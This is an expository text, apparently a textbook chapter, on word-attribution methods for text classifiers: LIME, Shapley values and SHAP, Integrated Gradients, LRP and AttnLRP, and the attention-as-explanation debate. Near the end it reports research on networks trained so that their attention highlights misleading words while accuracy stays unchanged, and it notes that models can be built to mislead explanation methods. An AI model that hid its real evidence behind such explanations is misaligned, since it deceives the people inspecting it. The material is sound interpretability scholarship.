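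LIME's coefficients can be stable even when its linear model imitates the classifier poorly. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a study of numerical data, reports a median R² of 0.545 for LIME, so the linear model accounted for only about half the variation in the classifier's outputs. A user can check this fit by testing the linear model on new altered texts. The eli5 tutorial does so with an artificial classifier that chooses the medical category if a text contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. LIME identified "medication" but missed the second rule, and its linear model matched the classifier's label on only 79 per cent of the new texts, weighted by similarity, compared with 99 per cent for the kidney-stone example. A user can tell from the low figure that the explanation is incomplete, but not what is missing.

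### Shapley values and "not good"

Shapley values divide up the score by a fixed rule instead of fitting a line to it. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share a team's winnings among its members. For a text, the words are the players and the classifier's score is the winnings. Let v(S) be the score when only the words in set S are present. In a text of n words, the contribution of word i is

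φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The formula therefore averages over all orderings, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues did for their three-feature system.

For example, a hypothetical sentiment classifier gives the text "not good" a score of −1.5. With words removed, the score is +2 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and 0 for an empty text.

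- If "good" comes first, it raises the score from 0 to +2. If it comes second, it lowers the score from −0.5 to −1.5, a change of −1. The average is +0.5.
- If "not" comes first, it lowers the score from 0 to −0.5. If it comes second, it lowers the score from +2 to −1.5, a change of −3.5. The average is −2.

Other methods give different numbers for the same classifier.

| Question | good | not | Sum |
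|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the word add to an empty text? | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| How much would the score fall without the word? | −1.0 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| How much does the word add on average, over both orders? (Shapley) | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual score, but they could mislead someone editing the text. "Good" has a positive Shapley value, yet removing it would raise the score from −1.5 to −0.5. Leave-one-out deletion correctly gives "good" a negative value for this purpose. So the sign of a word's contribution can depend on what is being measured, even when every calculation is correct.

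LIME can give yet another answer. Its random copies always lack at least one word, so here they are "good", "not" and the empty text. If all copies have equal weight, a linear model fits these three perfectly with +2 for "good" and −0.5 for "not". It predicts +1.5 for "not good", but the true score is −1.5. Longer texts are less extreme, but LIME's objective doesn't force the coefficients to add up to the score.

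Shapley values are the only contributions that satisfy four conditions, which *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. Efficiency means the contributions add up to the difference between the full score and the score with nothing present. Symmetry means words that have the same effect in every combination get equal contributions. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, each word's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two models. The dummy axiom means a word that never changes the score gets 0. In the filter that reacts to "free" or "prize", symmetry and efficiency together give each word 0.45, half the difference between 0.95 and 0.05, whereas leave-one-out deletion gave both 0.

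### How SHAP estimates them

A text of 30 words has more than a billion subsets, so exact calculation is seldom possible. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, estimated the contributions from a random sample instead. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, and named their own approach SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with different weights. If a text has M words and a copy keeps k of them, the copy's weight is

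(M − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose k words from M) × k × (M − k) ]

In a ten-word text, a copy that keeps one or nine words has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. A single word's effect is easiest to see when almost all the other words are absent or almost all are present. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full text, so the linear model has to match the classifier's scores for both exactly.

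For "not good", requiring an exact match changes the result. The one-word copies alone would give +2 and −0.5, which add up to +1.5, but the total must be −1.5. The regression splits the difference of −3 equally between the two words, which gives the Shapley values, +0.5 and −2.

Lundberg and Lee argued that people find such contributions natural. They told 30 people about a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither, and asked them to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms. Another 52 people divided a prize among three men, where the size of the prize depended on the best score any of them achieved. The most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the alternatives. This is evidence about plausibility, because it shows how people like to share credit. It does not help a patient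 with both symptoms, because SHAP gives the cough +1 even though losing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5.

The exact sum also doesn't show that an estimate is good, because Kernel SHAP's regression forces the contributions to add up to the total even when they are badly estimated. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* checked 3,240 Kernel SHAP explanations and found that the contributions matched the totals to within about 2 parts in 10¹⁶.

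### What takes the place of a missing word

The proof that Shapley values are unique assumes that v(S), the score for part of a text, is given, so whoever uses them must decide how to obtain that score. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) showed that 26 explanation methods differ in how they remove features, which output they explain, and how they summarise the effects.

In theory, SHAP uses the average output over all texts that contain the words in S. In practice, programs delete the missing words or replace them with something else. For example, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) replaced them with the padding token, which normally fills unused space at the end of a text, in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. A network may react differently to that token than to deletion, which would change the contributions.

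The replacement can also be an ordinary phrase. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) explained a model's sentiment score for a sentence about a company that reported "strong earnings for this quarter". The sentence scored 0.94 on a scale from −1 to +1. Their baseline, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scored −0.04. "Strong" had no counterpart in the baseline and received 0.95. "Earnings", compared with "financial statement", received 0.05, and "for this quarter", compared with "for this year", received −0.02. These figures add up to 0.98, the difference between the two sentences' scores. The 0.05 means only that the model treated "earnings" much like "financial statement", not that "earnings" hardly matters in general. If the baseline had said "weak earnings", "earnings" would have received exactly 0, because it would have been the same in both sentences.

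Deleting words often leaves texts that nobody would write, such as "movie bad", and the classifier may respond to them unpredictably. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model fill the gaps with fluent text. For each explanation it wrote 20 versions, half meant to keep the label and half to change it. They compared the resulting word scores with the words that human annotators had marked as important in 150 texts. On film-review sentences, the method scored 0.681, 34 per cent higher than LIME, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and a random ranking gets 0.5. But the language model was told which label each version should have, and the procedure favoured replacing words with strong sentiment. Both of these choices could bring the explanations closer to human opinion without making them more faithful to the classifier.

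Altered texts are also different enough from real ones that developers can build a model to mislead these methods.

### How many queries are enough

Yang and colleagues measured how much Kernel SHAP's results depend on chance. They explained a neural classifier's decisions on 500 restaurant reviews five times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which copies the program makes. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means two runs put the words in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

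| Altered copies per review | Rank correlation between runs | Words shared by two top-five lists | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |

With 200 copies, two lists of the five most important words had about one word in common. Sampling random orderings of the words was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.84 from 25 orderings, but it took 184 seconds per review. Stability fell noticeably even in texts of about 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the stable scores directly, which took less than 0.05 seconds. Its scores do not change from run to run, but they can be consistently wrong because they are predictions of an estimate.

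Researchers still use small samples. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) describes experiments with Kernel SHAP at 100 evaluations per text, on similar classifiers and on film reviews. Short sentences need fewer samples than restaurant reviews do, but with only 100 evaluations, some of the differences between explanations could come from the random seed.

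Language models that generate answers add another source of randomness, because the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the Shapley conditions can then fail. For example, two words with identical effects may get different contributions because the model's answers varied between runs.

### Words, phrases or characters

The user also has to decide what to remove. A Shapley calculation can treat letters, words, sentences or features inside a network as its players. If "not good" is a single unit, its contribution is −1.5. Grouping the words this way removes the conflict over the sign of "good", but also any information about how the two words interact.

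LIME's linear model can fit a classifier closely even when the units being removed are the wrong ones. The eli5 tutorial applies LIME to a classifier that reads sequences of four or five characters. Removing whole words produced a convincing explanation, and the linear model predicted the classifier's probabilities about as closely as it had in the kidney-stone example. But the explanation did not match the classifier's true weights, which were available in this case. Removing single characters showed that only the first part of "medication" mattered, but the rest of the result was noisy. Even with 50,000 copies instead of 5,000, the linear model agreed with the classifier on only 86 per cent of new copies, and the explanation took longer to compute than the classifier had taken to train.

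Longer units suit longer texts, since there are fewer of them to test and the evidence is often a phrase. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that lets users choose the units. They can start with words, sentences or paragraphs, then select any phrase and separate it from the rest. The tool removes random combinations of these units, sends each altered prompt to a language model ten times, and records how often the answer meets a condition, such as containing "no". Kernel SHAP then estimates each unit's contribution.

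In one example, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant served only steak tartare, and the customer loved beef but would not eat raw meat. The model correctly answered "no". Sentence-level contributions identified the two relevant sentences, but did not show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. The user therefore separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", which had high contributions. The tool's fidelity score, which measures how quickly the answer changes as the highest-ranked text is removed or restored, rose from 0.77 to 0.96. The score gives users some protection against dividing a text until the explanation matches what they already believed.

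Boyle and colleagues tested the tool in two stages. First, ten people, six of them experienced in machine learning, used it to explain answers to five kinds of task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users rated its ease of use at 5.0 and the novices at 3.0, though both groups found it helpful for understanding the model (5.8 and 6.3). Four experts then compared some of these explanations with those of two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, which choose the units themselves. The experts judged the person's explanation most helpful 64 per cent of the time, MExGen's 28 per cent and PartitionSHAP's 8 per cent. People did best on questions that required combining several facts, where they could put each fact in its own unit. The percentages are rough because they come from only four judges and ten sets of explanations. They also measure what experts found helpful, not whether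 the chosen units matched those the model used.

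## Gradients and relevance propagation in neural classifiers

LIME and SHAP need only a classifier's outputs, but they can take thousands of runs of the classifier to explain one text. Someone with access to the network's internal computations can use them to score words instead, sometimes with a single extra pass through the network.

### A weight for one text only

A neural network has no single weight for "free", because it combines the word's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, with those of the words around it. In a much simplified example, suppose "free" has a value of 2, and the network multiplies it by a factor that depends on the surrounding words, 0.9 in "free tickets" and 0.1 in "free on Monday". The spam scores are then 1.8 and 0.2. A small increase in the value of "free" raises the score by 0.9 times that amount in the first text and 0.1 times that amount in the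 second. This rate of change is the gradient. It resembles a weight in logistic regression, except that it applies to one text and to small changes.

Training a neural network uses gradients, so standard software already computes them. One backward pass, from the score to the embeddings, gives a gradient for every number in every embedding. A gradient score measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to a token by adding up the absolute values of that token's gradients. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. In logistic regression, this gives weight times count, the same contribution as in the table for Anna's email.

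Here are both calculations for "tickets", in an invented network that splits the word in two and uses two numbers per token.

| Piece | Embedding | Gradients | Gradient score | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ticket | 0.5, −2.0 | 1.0, 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 |
| s | 1.0, 0.5 | −0.4, 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 |
| **tickets** | | | **2.1** | **+0.2** |

The last row adds up the scores of a word's pieces. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that sums of absolute or squared gradients can be added up over larger units. But these sums are never negative, so the total grows with each extra piece, and a rare word split into five pieces may outrank a common word just because it has more pieces. Averaging over the pieces avoids this, but the word scores then no longer add up to the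 total for the text.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) computed gradient scores for three networks that classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. In "I hate the movie", the word "hate" had a high score in all three networks. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's gradient scores were high only in the second clause. Yet that network correctly labelled the whole sentence very negative and labelled "though the plot is interesting" positive on its own, so the opening clause must have decided the label despite its words' low scores. Li and colleagues concluded that gradients are only a rough guide to contributions when a network is highly non-linear.

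### Integrated Gradients

A gradient can even be zero for a word that matters. Suppose a score is the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is 1 if "free" is present and x₂ is 1 if "prize" is present. With both words, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. A slight change to either input leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are 0. Leave-one-out deletion also gives both words 0, as it did for the earlier filter that reacted to either word. The score is saturated, meaning that more evidence no longer changes it.

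Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed measuring gradients all the way from a baseline to the text, a method they named Integrated Gradients. Let F be the network's score, x the input and x′ the baseline. The point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input as α goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the score at that point changes at the rate

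Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

where ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for input i at that point. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so

F(x) − F(x′) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα

Each term of this sum is the contribution of one input, so the contributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline's score. This property is called completeness.

In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0 for both words, both inputs equal α along the path and their sum is 2α. Each gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5, when the score stops rising, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5, so each word gets a contribution of 0.5 and the two add up to the score of 1. Shapley values give the same contributions here.

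Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of 0 for both and inputs of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. On the straight path from the baseline to the inputs, x₁ is always smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

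They also proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. Sarpong and Commey caution that Integrated Gradients still rests on assumptions, because such proofs fix the type of method in advance.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps. Five equal steps in the saturated example give each word 0.4, for a total of 0.8 instead of 1. With 101 steps, the total is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the actual difference in scores, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the two and add steps if they differ. This check is less informative for Kernel SHAP, which forces its contributions to match the total. It tests only the arithmetic,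 so an explanation based on a poor baseline can still pass.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that identified what kind of answer a question called for. The words' contributions mostly matched familiar rules, such as "how many" indicating a number. They also revealed a shortcut in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", where the network treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

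### No obvious blank text

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for pictures. Text has no clear equivalent, and developers usually choose among three substitutes for a word's embedding.

The first baseline is a list of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. They acknowledge that it is not a valid input, since no token has that embedding. Arras, Puri and colleagues warn that a zero baseline may be a poor choice, citing evidence from image classifiers.

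The padding token is a real token, but networks are normally set to ignore it, so a sentence with padding in the middle that the network must process is unlike its usual input.

The mask token is closer to the inputs that BERT, a widely used language network from 2018, was trained on, because that training hid words behind masks and made the network predict them. But the network may partly infer a masked word from its neighbours, and a text made up entirely of masks is unlike anything in its training. Many newer language models have no mask token.

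The choice changes the contributions even in a linear model. Suppose the score is twice a single embedding number, which is 1.5 for "free".

| Baseline | Embedding number | Contribution of "free" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | +3.0 |
| Padding | −0.3 | +3.6 |
| Mask | 0.4 | +2.2 |

Each contribution is correct for its own baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline whose score is near zero, so that the contributions account for nearly the whole prediction. For a spam filter, this score has to be the log-odds, because a baseline with a spam probability near zero would be a clearly legitimate message rather than a neutral one. Even when the baseline has the right score, the path is still a problem because it passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any word, such as the point halfway between "free" and a mask.

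### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the score itself instead of measuring its rate of change. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced it for images in 2015. The program starts with the score and hands it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the inputs that produced it. If input i has value xᵢ, and its connection to unit j has weight wᵢⱼ, its relevance is

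Rᵢ = Σ [xᵢ × wᵢⱼ / zⱼ] × Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the total input to unit j, Rⱼ is its relevance, and the sum covers every unit j that input i feeds. Programs add a tiny number to zⱼ to avoid dividing by zero. The conservation rule requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the original score.

In an invented network, "free" has the value 1 and "tickets" has the value 2. Unit A computes 2 × free + tickets, which is 4. Unit B computes tickets − free, which is 1. The score is A + 2B, or 6, so A receives a relevance of 4 and B receives 2.

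| Relevance passed back | free | tickets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | +2 | +2 | 4 |
| From B | −2 | +4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **0** | **+6** | **6** |

Gradient times input gives the same totals, because this network contains no constants and never multiplies one input by another. When a network does contain constants, it is less clear how to assign relevance. The saturated score, for example, can be computed as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). When both words are present, the max term is 0 and the whole score comes from the constant 1. Each word then gets 0 if constants keep their share of the relevance, or 0.5 if the program divides each constant's share equally among the inputs.

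Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, brought LRP to text and chose to share out the constants. They trained networks to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories, using 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 for testing. Each word had an embedding of 300 numbers, learned beforehand from other text, and they added up the relevance of all 300 to score the word. The best network, which processed words in pairs, classified 80.19 per cent of the test posts correctly, compared with 80.10 per cent for a linear SVM that used word counts.

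The two classifiers differed much more in their explanations than in their accuracy. The SVM's explanations included names such as "henry", because 79 per cent of that name's occurrences in the training data were in the space group. The network's top words for space were "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA". Although "weightlessness" never appeared in the training posts, the network could also use it because the word's embedding resembled those of related words, while the SVM ignored it.

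Part of the neatness came from the network's design. For each feature, the network kept only the strongest match in the post, and LRP gave that match all the relevance. If two phrases matched the same feature, the weaker one got no relevance from it, even if it would have become the strongest match once the other was removed.

Sensible words suggest only that an explanation is plausible, so Arras and colleagues also tested the scores by deleting words. They removed up to 50 words from each of 4,963 posts that were at least 100 words long. In posts the network had classified correctly, removing the words with the highest relevance first lowered accuracy faster than removing words by squared gradient or at random. In misclassified posts, removing the words with the most negative relevance for the true category corrected more labels than the alternatives did. Squared gradients are never negative,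 so they could not identify words that counted against the true category.

### What had to change for transformers

BERT and most language models since 2018 are transformers. Their attention layers compute weights for how much each token draws on the others, then multiply those weights by values computed from the tokens. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified these layers, along with the layers that rescale each token's numbers, as the main reasons gradient explanations were unreliable. It proposed treating the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants when passing relevance back through the network.

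Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that this leaves part of the network unexplained. Their version divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. The simplified filter for "free tickets", which multiplied 2 by 0.9, illustrates the difference if the context factor stands in for an attention weight and the baseline for Integrated Gradients is zero.

| Method | "free" | Context factor | Sum |
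|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Gradient times input | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| AttnLRP | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

With constant weights, "tickets" gets no credit for making "free" look like part of an offer. AttnLRP can pass that credit on to "tickets", but first it has to get through softmax, the step that turns raw attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax produces weights even without evidence. With four tokens and raw scores of 0, each weight is 0.25. Achtibat and colleagues therefore treat part of the result as a hidden constant and let it absorb some relevance. If zᵢ is a raw score, sᵢ its weight and Rᵢ the relevance arriving at that weight, the raw score receives

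zᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × ΣR)

where ΣR is the total relevance arriving at all the weights. A raw score of 0 thus receives nothing. Earlier rules that forced all the relevance through this step could produce wildly unstable numbers.

The equal split makes an explanation depend on the order in which the network multiplies its inputs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 receives half the relevance, 12, and the 2 and 3 receive 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12, and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each. The two networks always give the same output. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because it depends only on the function that the network computes.

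You and colleagues also compared the methods on BERT classifiers for short film-review sentences and for full-length reviews. They measured how closely each method's scores correlated with those from leave-one-out deletion, where 1 is perfect agreement. A separate removal score compares the effect of removing the least relevant tokens first with the effect of removing the most relevant first. A higher score means that the method better separates relevant tokens from less relevant ones.

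| Method | Sentences: agreement | Sentences: removal score | Full reviews: agreement | Full reviews: removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

You et al. attribute AttnLRP's weaker agreement with leave-one-out deletion on sentences largely to the softmax rule, which relies on a local slope and can miss the effect of removing a whole token. But leave-one-out is a questionable standard for long texts. On full reviews, both versions of LRP had about twice the removal score of leave-one-out. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, so deleting one word at a time misses the repeated evidence, as in the saturated example. This limitation does not account for the poor results of Integrated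 Gradients, which did badly on both measures despite its mathematical guarantees.

Other recent work has tried to make LRP more complete and easier to use. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions for transformers leave out each token's position, which breaks the conservation rule. This matters because position distinguishes "not good, just cheap" from "good, not just cheap". In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) replaced rules for whole layers with rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and multiplication. These rules covered 99.92 per cent of the operations in 15 kinds of network without special code for any of them, whereas the existing AttnLRP software needs a modified copy of each type of model.

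Arras, Puri and colleagues found a simpler way to run AttnLRP. They split each product into two equal halves and have the software treat one as a constant. This leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so ordinary gradient times input gives each factor half the relevance. On BERT, this ran nearly twice as fast as the original software. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses this kind of modified gradient to investigate mistakes by large language models, and also traces how relevance moves between their layers.

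### Cost, access and assumptions

| Method | Work for one text | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | One run per token, plus one | Outputs | Removing one word at a time reveals its importance |
| LIME and Kernel SHAP | Often thousands of runs | Outputs | Altered texts are a fair test of the classifier |
| Gradient scores and gradient times input | One run and one backward pass | Gradients | The effect of a tiny change represents the effect of the word |
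| Integrated Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Gradients and embeddings | The baseline and the straight path are suitable |
| LRP and AttnLRP | One run and one backward pass | Every internal operation | The rules divide relevance sensibly at each step |

Many companies offer their models only through an online service that returns text or probabilities. Their customers cannot compute gradients or relevance, so they have to use methods based on removing words, even when these are slow.

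When the network is available, the amount of computation a method needs is a poor guide to its quality. Arras, Puri and colleagues checked whether each method could find the subject that determined a verb's form. AttnLRP did best on Llama 3 models, but LRP with constant attention weights beat it on GPT-2, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Methods can also be biased towards certain positions or tokens. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on random strings of full stops and commas with random labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. On one type of network, plain gradients most often picked out the start of the string, while Integrated Gradients favoured full stops over commas.

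## Attention weights and extracted rationales

Gradients and relevance propagation calculate each word's contribution after a network has made its prediction. Some networks seem to make this unnecessary because they compute a weight for every word, or select a few words to use, as they make the prediction. Researchers hoped that these weights and selections would directly show the evidence behind the prediction.

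### What an attention weight measures

The debate about attention began with recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, often in both directions, and produce a list of numbers for each word. An attention layer scores each list and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights. If hᵢ is the list for word i and αᵢ is its weight, the classifier predicts the label from the weighted average

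h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

A word with a weight of 0.6 accounts for 60 per cent of the average, so it was natural to read the weight as the word's share of the evidence. Software can shade the words by weight without further calculation. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the resulting maps also looked like human reading patterns, while the rest of a recurrent network's internal activity was opaque. In 2016 Jiwei Li, Will Monroe and Dan Jurafsky called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

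But the list for a word also contains information about the words around it. Suppose a classifier reads "what a waste". The last two columns show the log-odds of a favourable review that it would compute from each word's list alone, first in a version that ignores neighbouring words and then in one that mixes them in.

| Word | Attention weight | Swapped weight | Score without neighbours | Score with neighbours |
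|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −2.0 |
| waste | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.7 | −2.2 |

In the version without neighbours, swapping the weights of "what" and "waste" raises the probability of a favourable review from 0.10 to 0.43. In the version with neighbours, the swap raises it only from 0.11 to 0.13, because the list for "what" already contains most of the information behind the verdict. The shading would look the same in both versions, but it shows where the evidence is only in the version without neighbours.

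### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of trained networks. They reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They compared the weights' ranking of the words with the rankings from gradients and from leave-one-out deletion. Across seven text-classification tasks, the average rank correlation for recurrent networks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. This fits the invented example, since attention agreed better with the other measures when each list described a single word.

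In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Many predictions hardly moved, even when a single word had originally held most of the weight. They also searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while changing the output by no more than 0.01. On a scale from 0, for identical weights, to 0.69, the difference was close to the maximum for many texts.

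One film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time". The network gave "waste" a high attention weight and predicted a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Moving nearly all the weight to "was" left the probability at 0.01. Jain and Wallace concluded that a map highlighting "waste" was misleading, since the two words could not both be responsible.

Hospital records were a partial exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

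### Erasing what the network attended to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard, testing only whether attention weights correctly ranked the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors represented. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the final layer. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted ratings from reviews, with five or ten possible labels. Some networks attended to sentences and others to individual words.

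Erasing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. But in networks with attention over sentences, between 84 and 90 per cent of documents kept their label whichever of the two was erased. This is partly because of redundancy. A question about sport, for example, may mention the subject in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith erased items one after another until the label changed. If attention ranks items well, following its order should change the label quickly. In each of the 16 networks they tried that mixed in context, a gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. Many labels changed only after a large share of the items had been erased, including many with tiny weights. In networks without context, labels changed much sooner, and attention ranked the items about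 as well as gradients or better.

### Can a network learn the misleading weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, after training, without checking whether any attention layer would produce them. An average full-length film review has 179 tokens, so many different weightings of its token vectors give almost the same output.

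Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On two news-classification tasks, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so they dropped both, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights varied from the starting point alone. The weights were stable for short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients were less surprising.

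They then trained a whole network to mislead. For each text, its training minimised

(difference from the original prediction) − λ × (difference from the original attention weights)

where λ sets how much the second goal matters. Because one attention layer had to produce the weights for every text, this was harder than adjusting each text separately, and the weights could not move as far without affecting the predictions. But it was possible. On full film reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with an average difference in weights of 0.405 out of 0.69.

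In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights pointed to informative words by imposing them on a simple classifier that processed each word separately and so could not use information from neighbouring words. The adversarial weights in the table come from networks trained with a larger λ of 0.001, and the last column gives those networks' own F1 scores.

| Task | Equal weights | Original attention | Adversarial attention | Adversarial network itself |
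|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.690 |
| Type of anemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.815 |
| Full film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.905 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier on every task, so they were not arbitrary. The adversarial weights were worse than equal weights on both film-review tasks. The anemia result is an outlier, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to a few predictive words that the adversarial network could not avoid.

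The table also supports the other side, because on full film reviews the adversarial network classified as well as the original while its attention highlighted poor evidence. A user who saw only its accuracy and highlighted words could not tell that the words were misleading. Also, a word that is useful to a second classifier is not necessarily one that the first classifier used.

### What the exchange settled

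The two sides wanted different things from an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted it to show faithfully which words were responsible for a prediction, and thought attention could not do this if very different weights led to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers *an* explanation, not the only one, and that a plausible explanation is not false just because another exists. They agreed that Jain and Wallace's requirement made sense for people who need faithful explanations, and that their own results should give those people pause. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several adequate explanations.

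The exchange established that attention in recurrent networks often falls on informative words but does not by itself show which words decided the label. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme caution in drawing conclusions from the weights, but notes that they can help diagnose a fault if someone already knows which part of the input matters. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied tasks in which one segment of the input determines the label. Ordinary training sometimes produced accurate networks whose attention failed to identify that segment. Training methods that concentrate attention on fewer segments helped.

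### Attention in current language models

A transformer has many attention layers, each with several sets of weights called heads, so no word has a single weight. Anyone who draws an attention map has to choose a layer and a head, or average over them. Each layer also mixes the words' lists of numbers again, which makes it even harder to tie a weight to one word.

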